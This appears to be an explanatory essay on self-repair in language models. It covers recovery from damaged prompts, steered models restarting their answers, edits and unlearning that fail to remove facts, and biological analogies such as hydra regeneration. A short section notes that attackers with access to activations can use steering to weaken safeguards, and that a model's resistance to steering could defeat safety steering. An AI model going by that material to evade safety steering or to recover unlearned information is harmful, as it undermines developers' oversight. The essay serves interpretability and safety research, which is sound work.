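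Even after a complete erasure, a successful probe shows only that the information is available again. Later components may have written more of it because it was missing, which would closely resemble self-repair, or they may write the same thing whether or not the information was erased. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to compare each later component's output in runs with and without the erasure, as McGrath and colleagues did after ablating layers.

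### Damaged prompts

Language models, like people, can often understand a sentence with several misspelled words. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied what happens inside a model when it correctly answers a damaged prompt.

Garg and Beck trained two small transformers, with 4 and 10 attention layers and no MLP layers, to continue number sequences such as 46, 47, 49, 52. In the tests, they replaced between 10% and 90% of the numbers in a sequence with zeros or other wrong numbers, but always left the last number intact. They also tested five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science questions, common-sense questions and reading comprehension. In these tests, they deleted words, replaced them with words like "the" and "of", scrambled their letters, or inserted irrelevant sentences, but left the answer choices and the correct answer intact.

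The 10-layer model was 99.9% accurate on clean sequences. Its accuracy dropped to 94.9% when zeros replaced 10% of the numbers, and to 67.0% when they replaced 30%. Accuracy fell to half when about 40% of the numbers were corrupted. In the pretrained models, deleting or replacing words did the most damage, and adding irrelevant sentences did the least.

Garg and Beck traced the effect of the corruption by running a damaged sequence and replacing the activations at some positions with those from the clean run. In the first layer of the 10-layer model, restoring a corrupted position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring the intact positions had more effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect came from restoring the last position. The pretrained models showed a similar pattern.

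Garg and Beck call this a two-phase repair process. But much of the pattern would appear in any transformer that uses the whole sequence, because attention has to move information to the last position before the model can make a prediction. The test also measures how much a clean activation changes the logit, which shows where the damage matters rather than where the model repairs it.

Another of their measurements suggests that many successful runs were never badly disrupted. When the 10-layer model answered correctly, the cosine similarity between its vector at the last position and the clean run's vector stayed at about 0.95 throughout the network. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. If later layers were undoing damage, we would expect the similarity to start low and then rise.

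In the pretrained models, a linear probe using only the first layer's output at the end of the damaged prompt predicted failure with an average ROC-AUC of 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. The probe doesn't need the clean prompt, so a company could use it to flag risky inputs before the model answers. Flagging the riskiest 10% of inputs would catch 16% to 33% of the failures, depending on the model and task.

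Garg and Beck also tested whether the recovery depended on particular attention heads. They made 4, 6 or all 8 heads attend equally to every token so far, in one layer of the 10-layer model at a time. The table gives accuracy averaged over the ten layers, with zeros as the corruption.

| Numbers replaced | No heads ablated | 4 heads ablated | 6 heads ablated | 8 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
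| 10% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Ablating the heads made little difference, and Garg and Beck conclude that recovery doesn't depend on any group of heads within a single layer. But the results are averaged over ten layers, which could hide an exception. With 30% of the numbers replaced, ablating all 8 heads lowered the average by 2 percentage points, which could mean a loss of 20 points in one layer and none in the other nine. Self-repair could also hide a layer's importance, because the other nine layers could have compensated.

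A simpler explanation for much of the recovery is that the prompts contain more information than the model needs. The last two numbers are enough to continue 2, 4, 0, 8, 10, so a model that ignores the zero can get the right answer without inferring that the zero replaced a 6. This redundancy in the input is similar to having two heads that each supply enough of the answer on their own.

Garg and Beck call the recovery spontaneous because they trained the small models only on clean sequences. However, they used 10% dropout, which randomly damages activations during training. Further training on damaged sequences helped a lot. After training with half the numbers corrupted, the 10-layer model could tolerate 90% corruption before its accuracy fell to half, and it still got 99.7% of clean sequences right.

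Garg and Beck treat recovery from damaged input as related to self-repair but distinct from it. Both can happen within one forward pass, and they may share some causes. But when only the input is damaged, no component has lost its function, and the results don't show later components making up for a lost contribution.

### Restarting while being steered

Steering changes what a model writes by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues steered models towards irrelevant topics and found that the largest one sometimes stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake and started again.

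The directions came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into thousands of "latents". Each latent has its own direction and often corresponds to a recognisable topic. The team asked 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, and added the direction of an unrelated latent at every token the model generated. They set the strength for each latent so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100. Another language model scored the answers and counted a new attempt only if the text explicitly started over.

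In one case, the team asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation, raising the score from 0 to 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, a formula from optics, because the steering was still on.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials, and the restart improved the answer in 3.8% of trials. This improvement rate was below 1% in each of four smaller models (Llama-3.1-8B and three versions of Gemma 2). Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. Steering Llama-3.3-70B with directions taken from random Wikipedia titles gave an improvement rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on using autoencoders.

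Restarts were most common at intermediate steering strengths. Weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering made the text too repetitive or incoherent for the model to recover.

### Rereading the mistake

A restart could mean that the model detects the disturbance in its activations, or just that it responds to the text it has already written. McKenzie and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities with a prefill test. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers written under steering, gave them to the same model as the start of its own answer, and let it continue without steering.

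Without steering, the model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, it restarted on the same questions in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts helped. Steering therefore seems to hinder restarts, and the off-topic text is enough to trigger them, so no internal monitor is needed to explain why the model starts over.

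The clearest difference from self-repair is timing. GPT-2 Small makes up for its missing name movers before it produces a new token, whereas Llama-3.3-70B restarts only after writing something wrong, which takes many forward passes. The two behaviors also seem to change with model size in opposite directions. Larger models in the Pythia family repaired less, but the largest model in McKenzie and colleagues' study restarted most often. This comparison is only suggestive, because they could not separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training.

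It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after restarting. Once it has written a few relevant sentences, those sentences make further relevant text more likely, which might be enough to overcome the steering. To test this, the team compared three kinds of steered text in 447 episodes:

| Steered text | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| Written with no earlier text to build on | 8.7 |
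| Written after a relevant passage from an unsteered run | 30.4 |
| Written by the model after its own restart | 54.5 |

The borrowed passage, which was as long as the text after the restart, raised the score by about 22 points, while the model's own restart raised it by about 46. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent relevant text explains roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may be more effective than an ordinary relevant passage, or from an internal mechanism that the restart triggers.

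Selection might also explain part of the difference. By the paper's definition, an episode counts only if the restart improved the answer, so the text after the restart had already been selected for quality, unlike the text after the borrowed passage. A fairer comparison would include the restarts that failed.

### The latents behind the restarts

The team also looked for internal features, or latents, that contribute to restarting. They paired each question with either its own answer or the answer to another question, and found 26 latents whose activity differed between the two cases. Setting all 26 to zero during steering cut the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the share with a successful restart from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random latents with similar activity didn't reduce either figure.

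These latents evidently contribute to restarts, but they don't look like dedicated detectors of mismatched answers. About half of them were no more active on mismatched answers than on matching ones, and three-quarters of the restarts still occurred after the latents were removed. Other features may normally cause many of the restarts, or later components may compensate for the missing latents. Such compensation would be ordinary self-repair, in a model that is also recovering through its text.

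The team repeated the test on 20 new questions. The rate of successful restarts was 5.0% with the latents intact and 3.8% with all 26 removed. Each condition had fewer than 240 trials, so the difference is about three responses and adds little to the main result.

A simple instruction had a much larger effect. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of responses with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. The share with a successful restart rose from 3.8% to 14.8%, so each attempt was about as likely to succeed as before. Training Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction also led to more restarts but no higher success rate per attempt.

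### Helpful and harmful steering

Developers can use steering to make a model more truthful or less likely to produce dangerous content. An attacker with access to the activations can use it to weaken the model's safeguards. McKenzie and colleagues note that resistance to steering could interfere with both uses, because the model cannot distinguish steering meant to help from steering meant to harm. An instruction that makes restarts more common might protect against an attack but also weaken a safety measure that relies on steering.

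The experiments don't show how large either effect would be. Restarts seem to depend on text that is visibly off topic, but safety steering is usually meant to produce text that still answers the question, so a slightly more honest or more cautious answer may contain nothing that looks like a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues deliberately left out most abstract directions because models have trouble identifying their effects as abnormal. Directions for honesty or refusal would often be in that group, and the team has not yet tested steering of this kind.

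Later layers might also cancel part of the added steering direction within each forward pass, as neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's outputs in undamaged models. This may be one reason why steering vectors often have to be large. Such cancellation would be much closer to self-repair than explicit restarts are, but counting restarts can't detect it. Researchers would have to add the direction at one layer and measure how much later components reduce its effect on the next token's logits.

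## Does compensation undo edits and unlearning?

Developers sometimes want to change what a trained model has learned, for example to correct an outdated fact or remove someone's phone number. Editing changes some of the model's weights so that it gives a new answer, while unlearning changes them so that it stops giving the old one. Both can appear to work until the old answer comes back.

There are three possible reasons a model may still produce a fact that editing or unlearning was meant to remove. The first is self-repair, in which later components respond to the change within the same forward pass. The second is that the model stored the fact along several routes, so blocking one leaves the others working as before. The third is relearning, in which further training changes the weights again and restores the fact.

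Suppose a model prefers the old answer by a margin of 3, and one component supplies 2 of it. An edit removes that component's contribution, which would leave a margin of 1. Later components then restore 1.4, so the margin is 2.4 and the model still gives the old answer.

However, the model would have given the old answer even without self-repair, because other routes supplied the remaining 1 of the margin. Self-repair decides the outcome only if the lost contribution was larger than the whole margin. If the component had supplied 3.5 while others subtracted 0.5, removing it would have left a margin of −0.5, and the model would have changed its answer. Self-repair that restored 70% of the 3.5 would raise the margin to 1.95, and the model would keep its old answer.

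### Writing a new fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The team first looked for where GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. They then restored the original activations at one position and layer at a time, a form of denoising called causal tracing.

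Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. The middle MLP layers accounted for most of the effect at that token, so Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers store facts about the subject.

ROME treats the output matrix W of one such layer as a lookup table. A vector k representing the subject goes in, and a vector containing facts about the subject comes out. ROME searches for a vector v that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix so that k produces v:

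W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C summarises the layer's inputs on ordinary text and helps limit the effect on other facts. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which equals v.

The team tested ROME by writing false facts into GPT-2 XL. The model then preferred the new answer to the old one on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. The edits mostly left facts about similar subjects intact. The model preferred the right answer on 75.4% of prompts about them, down from 78.1% before the edits.

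Self-repair doesn't prevent these edits, because ROME runs the whole network while it searches for v. Later components respond to each candidate vector, and the search looks for one that works despite their response. If the later components cancel 70% of what an edit adds to the new answer's margin, an edit that needs a net gain of 6 has to add 20. The search also puts random text before the prompt, so that the new fact doesn't depend on one context.

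Deleting a component's contribution is different because nothing adjusts the size of the change for how later components respond. The experimenter removes 2 from the margin, and those components determine how much of it the model loses. Many unlearning methods avoid this problem by training on the model's final output, which already includes any self-repair. They can still fail on prompts outside the training set, where later components may respond differently.

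### Where a fact is and where to change it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to edit a fact is where causal tracing finds it stored. They used ROME to edit 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They edited each fact at several layers and compared the edit's success at each layer with the tracing result there.

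The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful on facts with larger tracing effects (correlation of −0.13).

One reason may be that ROME works at almost any layer. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

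They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at others. They did not test whether self-repair contributes to the mismatch, and their results can be explained without it. Causal tracing restores activations instead of removing them, so a backup can't hide a component's importance as it does in an ablation.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, propose an explanation based on several routes. They used 2,000 factual prompts each with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which should continue with "German".

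The team passed the vectors for "Angela Merkel" through only a few chosen layers. The skipped layers received activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates instead, whose answer is "English". If the model still answered "German", it retrieved the fact without the skipped layers.

In about 80% of cases, the team found a second set of layers that could also produce the answer. This second route was longer and went deeper, finishing at about layer 14 on average in Llama, compared with about layer 5 for the first. An edit that blocks the first route might therefore leave the second available.

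These routes could support either redundancy or self-repair, depending on whether the later layers contribute more when the early ones fail. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses the deeper route at all in a normal run.

### Hidden by an edit

Since several routes exist, how can an edit to one layer succeed? Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that ROME suppresses the old fact without erasing it. In three models, they studied ROME and MEMIT, a related method that spreads the change over several layers.

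They trained a mask that sets some of an edited layer's weights to zero, using the same positions for every fact. Depending on the model and method, the mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights. On facts not used to train the mask, it made the model prefer the old answer again in 68% to 82% of cases. Keeping the mask in place during new ROME edits lowered their success rate from 98% to 38%.

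Holmov and colleagues attribute the edits' success to attention. In GPT-2 XL, ROME increased the edited layer's contribution to the answer to about 35 times its usual size. Later attention layers then contributed much more to the new answer, while later MLP layers' contributions changed relatively little. The mask removed most of the extra attention contribution.

The return of the old answer is good evidence that the edit left the information in the model, but it isn't self-repair, because the researchers brought the answer back by disabling part of the edit. It also doesn't prove that the model has another route to the information, because ROME adds a correction to W without deleting the original matrix, and disabling the correction may uncover the fact in the same layer.

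An edit can also fail without further changes to the weights. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct to change its answer about who the US president is. The edited model gave the new answer to a plain prompt but returned to the old one when the prompt began with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

AlphaEdit, a newer editing method, succeeded on 100% of plain prompts in one test. When a Wikipedia summary of the old answer came before the prompt, the model gave the old answer 73% of the time. The 73% figure is not an estimate of how often edits fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built the test set from cases that had already shown the problem.

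Xie and colleagues traced the reversals to attention heads in later layers, which add information about the old answer at the last position. This looks a lot like self-repair, but all of these prompts mention the old answer, so the heads may be copying it from the prompt, as the name movers in GPT-2 Small do. They might copy it just as strongly in the unedited model. To identify self-repair, researchers would have to compare the same heads on the same prompt before and after the edit.

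### Unlearning and the source of a fact

Unlearning can also hide an answer without removing the information behind it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that training can leave a fact in the model's internal vectors but keep it from affecting the final step, which turns those vectors into words. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports recovering some forgotten knowledge without retraining, and suggests that unlearning may act more like suppression than removal.

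Neither result requires self-repair, but leftover information could make self-repair possible. In the toy coupling f = 0.7(u − x), the later component can compensate for the missing x only because it receives u separately. If unlearning also removes u, the component can't compensate. This is a reason to target the components that look up a fact rather than those that write the answer.

Guo, Syed and colleagues took this approach in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One task was to change which sport the model associates with an athlete. They trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the activations at each layer, and identified the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply. They then trained only the MLPs in those layers so that the model would give a different answer.

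For comparison, the team chose the same number of parameters by their effect on the model's output. Edits to the fact-lookup layers held up better when the team changed the question to multiple choice, and when it retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half.

Self-repair might explain part of this advantage, because it can distort the results of a method that measures only the output. Guo and colleagues instead suggest that output-based methods may tend to select components that extract and format the answers to many questions, and that changing those components leaves the fact available to another kind of prompt.

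It is hard to check whether an unlearning method changes the right weights, because nobody knows exactly where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore built models with known storage locations. They trained 1- and 7-billion-parameter models on the personal details of invented people, who were divided into groups. Each group's details could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

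The team then scored how well each unlearning method's changes picked out the weights that held the unwanted details, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored only 0.515, even though it had largely stopped the model from giving the addresses. A simple method that received the correct locations scored 0.915.

After some further training, the method with the correct locations leaked the fewest email addresses, but the best existing method was just as resistant on numerical details. Because the test changes the weights again, it measures resistance to relearning and can't show whether self-repair occurred. Boglioni and colleagues also warn that ordinary models may not store facts in such well-defined places.

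*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) introduces LOCUS, which uses activation patching on 128 contrasting prompts to decide where to remove a capability. LOCUS can delay the capability's return during later training. But patching can miss backup components, so LOCUS might leave some in place.

Having more routes to a fact, through its connections to other facts, doesn't always make it harder to remove. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that well-connected facts were easier to recall before unlearning, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After one method of unlearning, they were less likely than other facts to survive, with average correlations of −0.14 to −0.25. The paper suggests that connected facts share weights, so removing one also damages the others.

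### Relearning after pruning

An experiment by Lo and colleagues shows how relearning differs from self-repair. They removed half of DistilBERT's neurons and retrained the model until it could recognise names again. The layer with the largest share of neurons associated with place names was the last layer before the removal and layer 4 of 6 after retraining. Self-repair can't shift work to an earlier layer like this, because that layer has already finished by the time a later one fails.

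The neurons that relearned place names had often responded to something similar before. One neuron originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes through the training data, it also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese".

In the same study, removing the half of DistilGPT2's neurons most associated with place names lowered its F1 score for all names only from 0.434 to 0.385 before any retraining. Removing a random half lowered the score from 0.443 to 0.219. Relearning can't explain why the first removal did so little damage, because the model hadn't yet been retrained. The cause could be self-repair or plain redundancy, but the F1 scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

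Further training can also weaken an edit. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that later training erased edited facts more readily than the model's original knowledge, about 80% of which remained. According to *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), AlphaEdit's edits were easier to remove than MEMIT's. In one case, though, training GPT-2 XL on unrelated data raised the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits by 3.37 percentage points.

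An erased fact can partly return without retraining on it. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes erasing a fact about the Eiffel Tower from Qwen2-0.5B, a small model, and then erasing two unrelated concepts. The loss on the Eiffel Tower fact rose from 0.05 in the original model to 8.91 after the first erasure, then fell to 5.21 after the second and 4.85 after the third. The model had recovered some of the fact, but its loss was still far above the original.

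Each erasure changed the weights, so this isn't self-repair within a single forward pass. It could be a related effect if the later erasures damaged something that was suppressing the fact, but the change in loss doesn't establish that.

### Protection against unwanted damage

Compensation can also help someone editing a model. Later components respond to a change in their input whether or not it was intended, so they may offset some of the accidental damage. In the smallest Pythia model, they did so when Gupta and colleagues stored some of its weights at lower precision. Self-repair could similarly limit the harm when pruning or editing weakens an unrelated ability.

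Self-repair offers only limited protection against the damage edits cause. Holmov and colleagues found that ROME raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on ordinary text from 17.8 to an average of 44.5, while MEMIT raised it only to 17.9. They didn't measure how much damage later components offset for either method, so we can't attribute the difference to self-repair.

Collateral damage also depends on how much the unwanted knowledge overlaps with the model's other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared different models using the same data and the same three unlearning methods. With every method, models with more separate representations could forget the target while losing less other knowledge.

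### Testing whether a change has worked

Ahmad and colleagues list evaluating unlearning among the uses of ablation where self-repair can give misleading results. A tester should therefore run the whole model after the change and measure its answer. In the opening example, subtracting the component's direct effect predicts a margin of 1, but running the ablated model gives 2.4.

A tester who wants to delete an answer should remove the primary component, search for its backups while it is gone, and then remove those too. In the example, preventing the later components from restoring 1.4 would lower the margin to 1. The model would still give the old answer, so the tester would know that other routes remain. The tester should also check unrelated tasks, because backups can contribute to other tasks, as they do in GPT-2 Small.

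The choice of test prompts can reverse the verdict on a method. In *Editing as Unlearning* (2025), AlphaEdit was one of the two best editing methods for unlearning and still worked well when the questions were reworded. But it was the weakest of the three existing methods that Boglioni and colleagues tested on email addresses, and it often failed in Xie and colleagues' tests when the prompt mentioned the old answer. A useful test would include paraphrases, multiple-choice questions, related facts and prompts that mention the old answer, and would report results for each kind of prompt separately, since an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.

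*Forgetting Is Not a Fix* recommends repeating the checks after every later edit, and the results on fine-tuning suggest doing the same after further training. If the old answer returns, the tester can use the same prompt to compare each later component's direct effect on that answer before and after the original change. Only a larger contribution from those components or from the final rescaling would point to self-repair. No published study appears to have traced a failed edit or failed unlearning to self-repair in this way.

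## Does self-repair resemble regeneration in living things?

In the Greek myth, the Hydra grows two heads for each one that Heracles cuts off and becomes more dangerous, whereas language models usually end up worse off after losing a component. McGrath and colleagues concede in a footnote that their name, the "Hydra effect", isn't entirely faithful to the myth, because sometimes only one "head" grows in importance and the compensation is incomplete on average. Overcorrection, which would fit the myth better, occurred in the three smallest Pythia models but not in the three largest.

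Hydra is also the name of a small freshwater animal that regrows its head. An animal that rebuilds itself seems to be aiming at a complete body, so if self-repair worked the same way, it might be evidence that a model aims at its answers.

### Regrowing a body

A hydra is a tube with a mouth and tentacles at one end and a sticky foot at the other. If a researcher cuts it in half, the lower half grows a working head in three to four days, according to *The Wnt/β-catenin/TCF/Sp5/Zic4 Gene Network That Regulates Head Organizer Activity in Hydra*. A piece of about 300 cells, roughly 1% of an adult, can grow into a whole animal.

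That last figure comes from *Generic injuries are sufficient to induce ectopic Wnt organizers in Hydra* (Cazet, Cho and Juliano, 2021), which studied how a wound regrows the correct part. The researchers cut hydras across the middle, so that one half needed a new head and the other a new foot, and tracked gene activity at both wounds. After three hours, gene activity did not differ significantly between the two wounds, and both had activated Wnt signalling, which directs tissue to form a head. By eight hours, gene activity had begun to diverge, and Wnt signalling continued only where a head was growing.

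A hydra first responds to injury in the same way whatever is missing, and signals from the surrounding tissue determine what grows. Even a puncture could produce an extra head if researchers also cut off the existing head and foot, which normally prevent this. Similarly, in GPT-2 Small, the name mover attention heads hold back the backup heads until researchers remove the name movers. But the hydra grows a new head, while the model only changes the output of attention heads it already has.

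Planarian flatworms respond differently to a wound when tissue is missing. *Tissue absence initiates regeneration through Follistatin-mediated inhibition of Activin signaling* (Gaviño, Wenemoser and colleagues, 2013) describes two bursts of cell division after an injury. The first comes six hours after any wound. The second comes after 48 hours, and only if the wound removed a significant amount of tissue.

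The second burst depends on a gene called *follistatin*, which is more active at wounds where tissue is missing. When the team suppressed this gene, the first burst still occurred but the second did not, and the worms failed to regrow. Follistatin seems to work by blocking activin proteins, which hold regeneration back. When the team also suppressed one of the activin genes, 19 of 23 worms regrew normally.

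*Learning about loss*, a commentary on the study, suggests that the Follistatin protein may act as a sensor for how much tissue has been lost, though it notes that what activates its gene was still unknown. According to *An insight into planarian regeneration*, almost any injury can start regeneration, but it proceeds only if tissue is missing or if the genes that mark positions in the body malfunction. The trigger may therefore be a mismatch between the tissue present and the signals for what belongs there.

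Suppressing *follistatin* had no visible effect on uninjured worms, even after 123 days, and they went on replacing old cells as usual. Researchers haven't found a language model component that, like *follistatin*, matters only after damage. Even the backup heads in GPT-2 Small are useful on other kinds of text.

### Cells on a grid

Neural cellular automata are a closer comparison because they are also trained neural networks. Each one is a grid of cells that all run the same small network. Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues showed in 2020 that such a system can grow an image from a single cell and regrow erased parts.

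Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, trained automata of this kind to draw a lizard. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Four of them set its colour and transparency, and the other 12 have no assigned meaning. At every step:

1. The cell reads its own numbers and those of its eight neighbours.
2. The network, which has about 8,000 parameters, computes a change.
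3. The cell adds this change to its numbers, though at each step a random share of the cells skip the update.

The automaton forms the lizard image within about 50 steps. Each step adds a change to the automaton's current state, much as a language model's layer adds its output to the residual stream. However, each layer has its own weights and runs once per token, while the automaton applies one network for as many steps as the experimenter chooses.

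*Neural Cellular Automata Can Respond to Signals* (2023) describes three kinds of training that Mordvintsev's team used. In "growing" training, the automaton runs for a set number of steps, and training reduces the difference between the result and the target image. In "persistent" training, finished images go back into a pool and become starting points for further training, so the network also learns to keep an image stable. "Regenerating" training also damages some of the images from the pool.

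Training on damage can greatly improve regrowth. In *Growing 3D Artefacts and Functional Machines with Neural Cellular Automata*, Sudhakaran, Grbic and colleagues (2021) grew three-dimensional structures in the video game Minecraft, including a moving caterpillar of 137 blocks. When they cut the caterpillar in half, an automaton trained on damage regrew 99% of the blocks, while one without this training regrew 30%. The gap may be smaller for other structures, since without damage training a tree regrew better than the machines did.

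*Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that automata trained on a single texture repair holes even without damage in their training, because the pool already trains them on their own earlier output. This supports the idea behind the iterative inference hypothesis, that a rule for improving an unfinished result will also improve a damaged one. But automata trained on several textures tended to produce patches of the wrong texture until the researchers added damage to the training. Perhaps the damage had removed the information about which texture belonged there, and the rule can't improve the result without it.

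Recovery in the lizard automata involves much of the grid. Masumori and colleagues erased a circle with a radius of five cells, and the system took hundreds of steps to return to its usual pattern of activity. To test whether distant cells contributed, they blocked all small updates outside a larger circle around the erased area. Recovery was significantly worse until this larger circle had a radius of 14 cells, which contained about 74% of the living cells.

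Blocking the cells' updates is much like freezing later components in a language model after an ablation, and it has a similar weakness. The cells make small updates even when the lizard is intact, so blocking them may also interfere with ordinary maintenance. Still, the result contrasts sharply with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, where a single head supplied at least 90% of the helpful attention response.

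None of this requires a separate damage signal, since each cell just responds to its neighbourhood, but researchers can add one. In *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025), the cells learned to indicate the direction of a missing part of their shape with more than 90% accuracy. The system could then rebuild most shapes from a few cells, a starting point that was not included in its training.

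### When a related gene takes over

Genetic compensation is more like self-repair than regeneration is, because it doesn't rebuild anything. In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) investigated why two ways of disrupting *egfl7*, a gene involved in forming blood vessels, have different effects in zebrafish. Embryos develop severe defects if researchers block production of the gene's protein, which is called a knockdown. But fish with a mutation that disables the gene itself look normal and grow into fertile adults.

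One possible explanation was that the knockdown chemical was simply toxic. To test this, the team injected it into the offspring of fish that each carried one mutant copy of *egfl7*. About a quarter of these embryos should have had two mutant copies, so if the chemical harmed all embryos equally, about eight of the 32 with defects should have been such mutants. Only three were, and at half the dose, only one of 42 was. The chemical evidently did most of its harm through its effect on *egfl7*, and something was protecting the mutants.

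The protection came at least partly from related proteins called Emilins. When the team compared more than 6,000 proteins in mutant and normal embryos, only Emilin3a differed significantly. Its level was over five times normal in the mutants but did not rise significantly after a knockdown. Supplying extra Emilin rescued many of the knockdown embryos, so these proteins can partly replace Egfl7.

El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, explain that the fish's compensation is triggered by faulty messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene from which a cell makes protein. Cells break down faulty copies, and the fragments can activate genes with similar sequences. A lack of Egfl7 doesn't explain the compensation, because the knockdown embryos also lacked most of their Egfl7 and didn't compensate.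 Deleting the whole gene leaves no faulty copies, so there is little or no compensation.

The response can also occur when nothing is missing. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, describe mouse cells with a mutation in the gene for β-actin, a structural protein. The gene for a related protein, γ-actin, became more active and stayed more active after researchers restored β-actin. Not every organism responds this way, since *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* found no sign of the response in wild yeast.

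Losing a protein can also cause compensation directly. El-Brolosy and Stainier describe mice that lack the gene *Rpl22* but still make proteins normally. The RPL22 protein normally inhibits a related gene, *Rpl22l1*, which becomes more active when the protein is missing and compensates for the loss. This is the best biological match for the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. In both cases, the part that normally does the job also suppresses its substitute, so removing that part makes the substitute more active without any need for a mechanism to detect the failure.

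In 2001, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally popularised the term "degeneracy" for the ability of structurally different parts to do the same job. Redundancy, as they use the word, involves identical parts. Egfl7 and the Emilins are degenerate in this sense, and so are the name movers and their backups, which have different weights and attend to the names in somewhat different ways. But degeneracy describes only what the parts can do. Self-repair also requires one part to change its contribution when the other is lost.

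### The cases side by side

| | Self-repair in language models | Hydra and planarians | Neural cellular automata | Genetic compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What returns? | Some of the effect on the output | The body part | The erased cells | Some or all of the function |
| Is there time for repeated correction? | Only as many rounds as there are later layers | Yes, days | Yes, as many steps as the experimenter allows | Yes, but the response may not depend on what is still missing |
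| Is an error detected? | No known damage signal | Planarians respond to missing tissue | Not separately, unless designers add it | Often a faulty message, not the lost function |
| Selected or trained on damage? | Only in models with dropout, as far as anyone knows | Probably selected, since injuries are common in nature | Depends on the training | Mutations are common in nature, but selection for this response is uncertain |
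| Does the repair last? | No, each forward pass has to produce it again | Yes | Yes, if the automaton can keep an image stable | Yes, mutant fish reach adulthood |
| How much damage is tolerated? | From a third to all of the lost contribution in Pythia, but not the loss of the first layer | In hydra, all but about 1% of the body | Half of a structure, after training on damage | One gene, or sometimes two, if a suitable relative remains |

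Self-repair has little in common with regeneration, such as regrowing a head. It doesn't restore the removed component or leave a lasting change in the model, and it stops as soon as the experimenter stops the ablation. Genetic compensation is a better comparison, although an animal can adjust over days, while a language model can adjust only through its remaining layers.

The number of rounds of correction matters because a hydra or an automaton can keep correcting errors until few are left. In a language model, a later layer can correct what earlier layers missed, but any error left after the last layer goes into the prediction.

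### Does compensation show that a model has a goal?

On one philosophical view, a system has a goal if it tends to reach the same end from different starting points and despite disturbances. Ernest Nagel defended a well-known version of this view. It explains why a thermostat seems more purposeful than a heater that is always on, and why regeneration looks purposeful too. The standard counterexample is a marble in a bowl, which returns to the bottom wherever someone pushes it. Most people don't think the marble has a goal, so returning to the same place can't be enough to have one. A stricter version also requires some part of the system to measure how far the system is from the end and act to reduce that distance.

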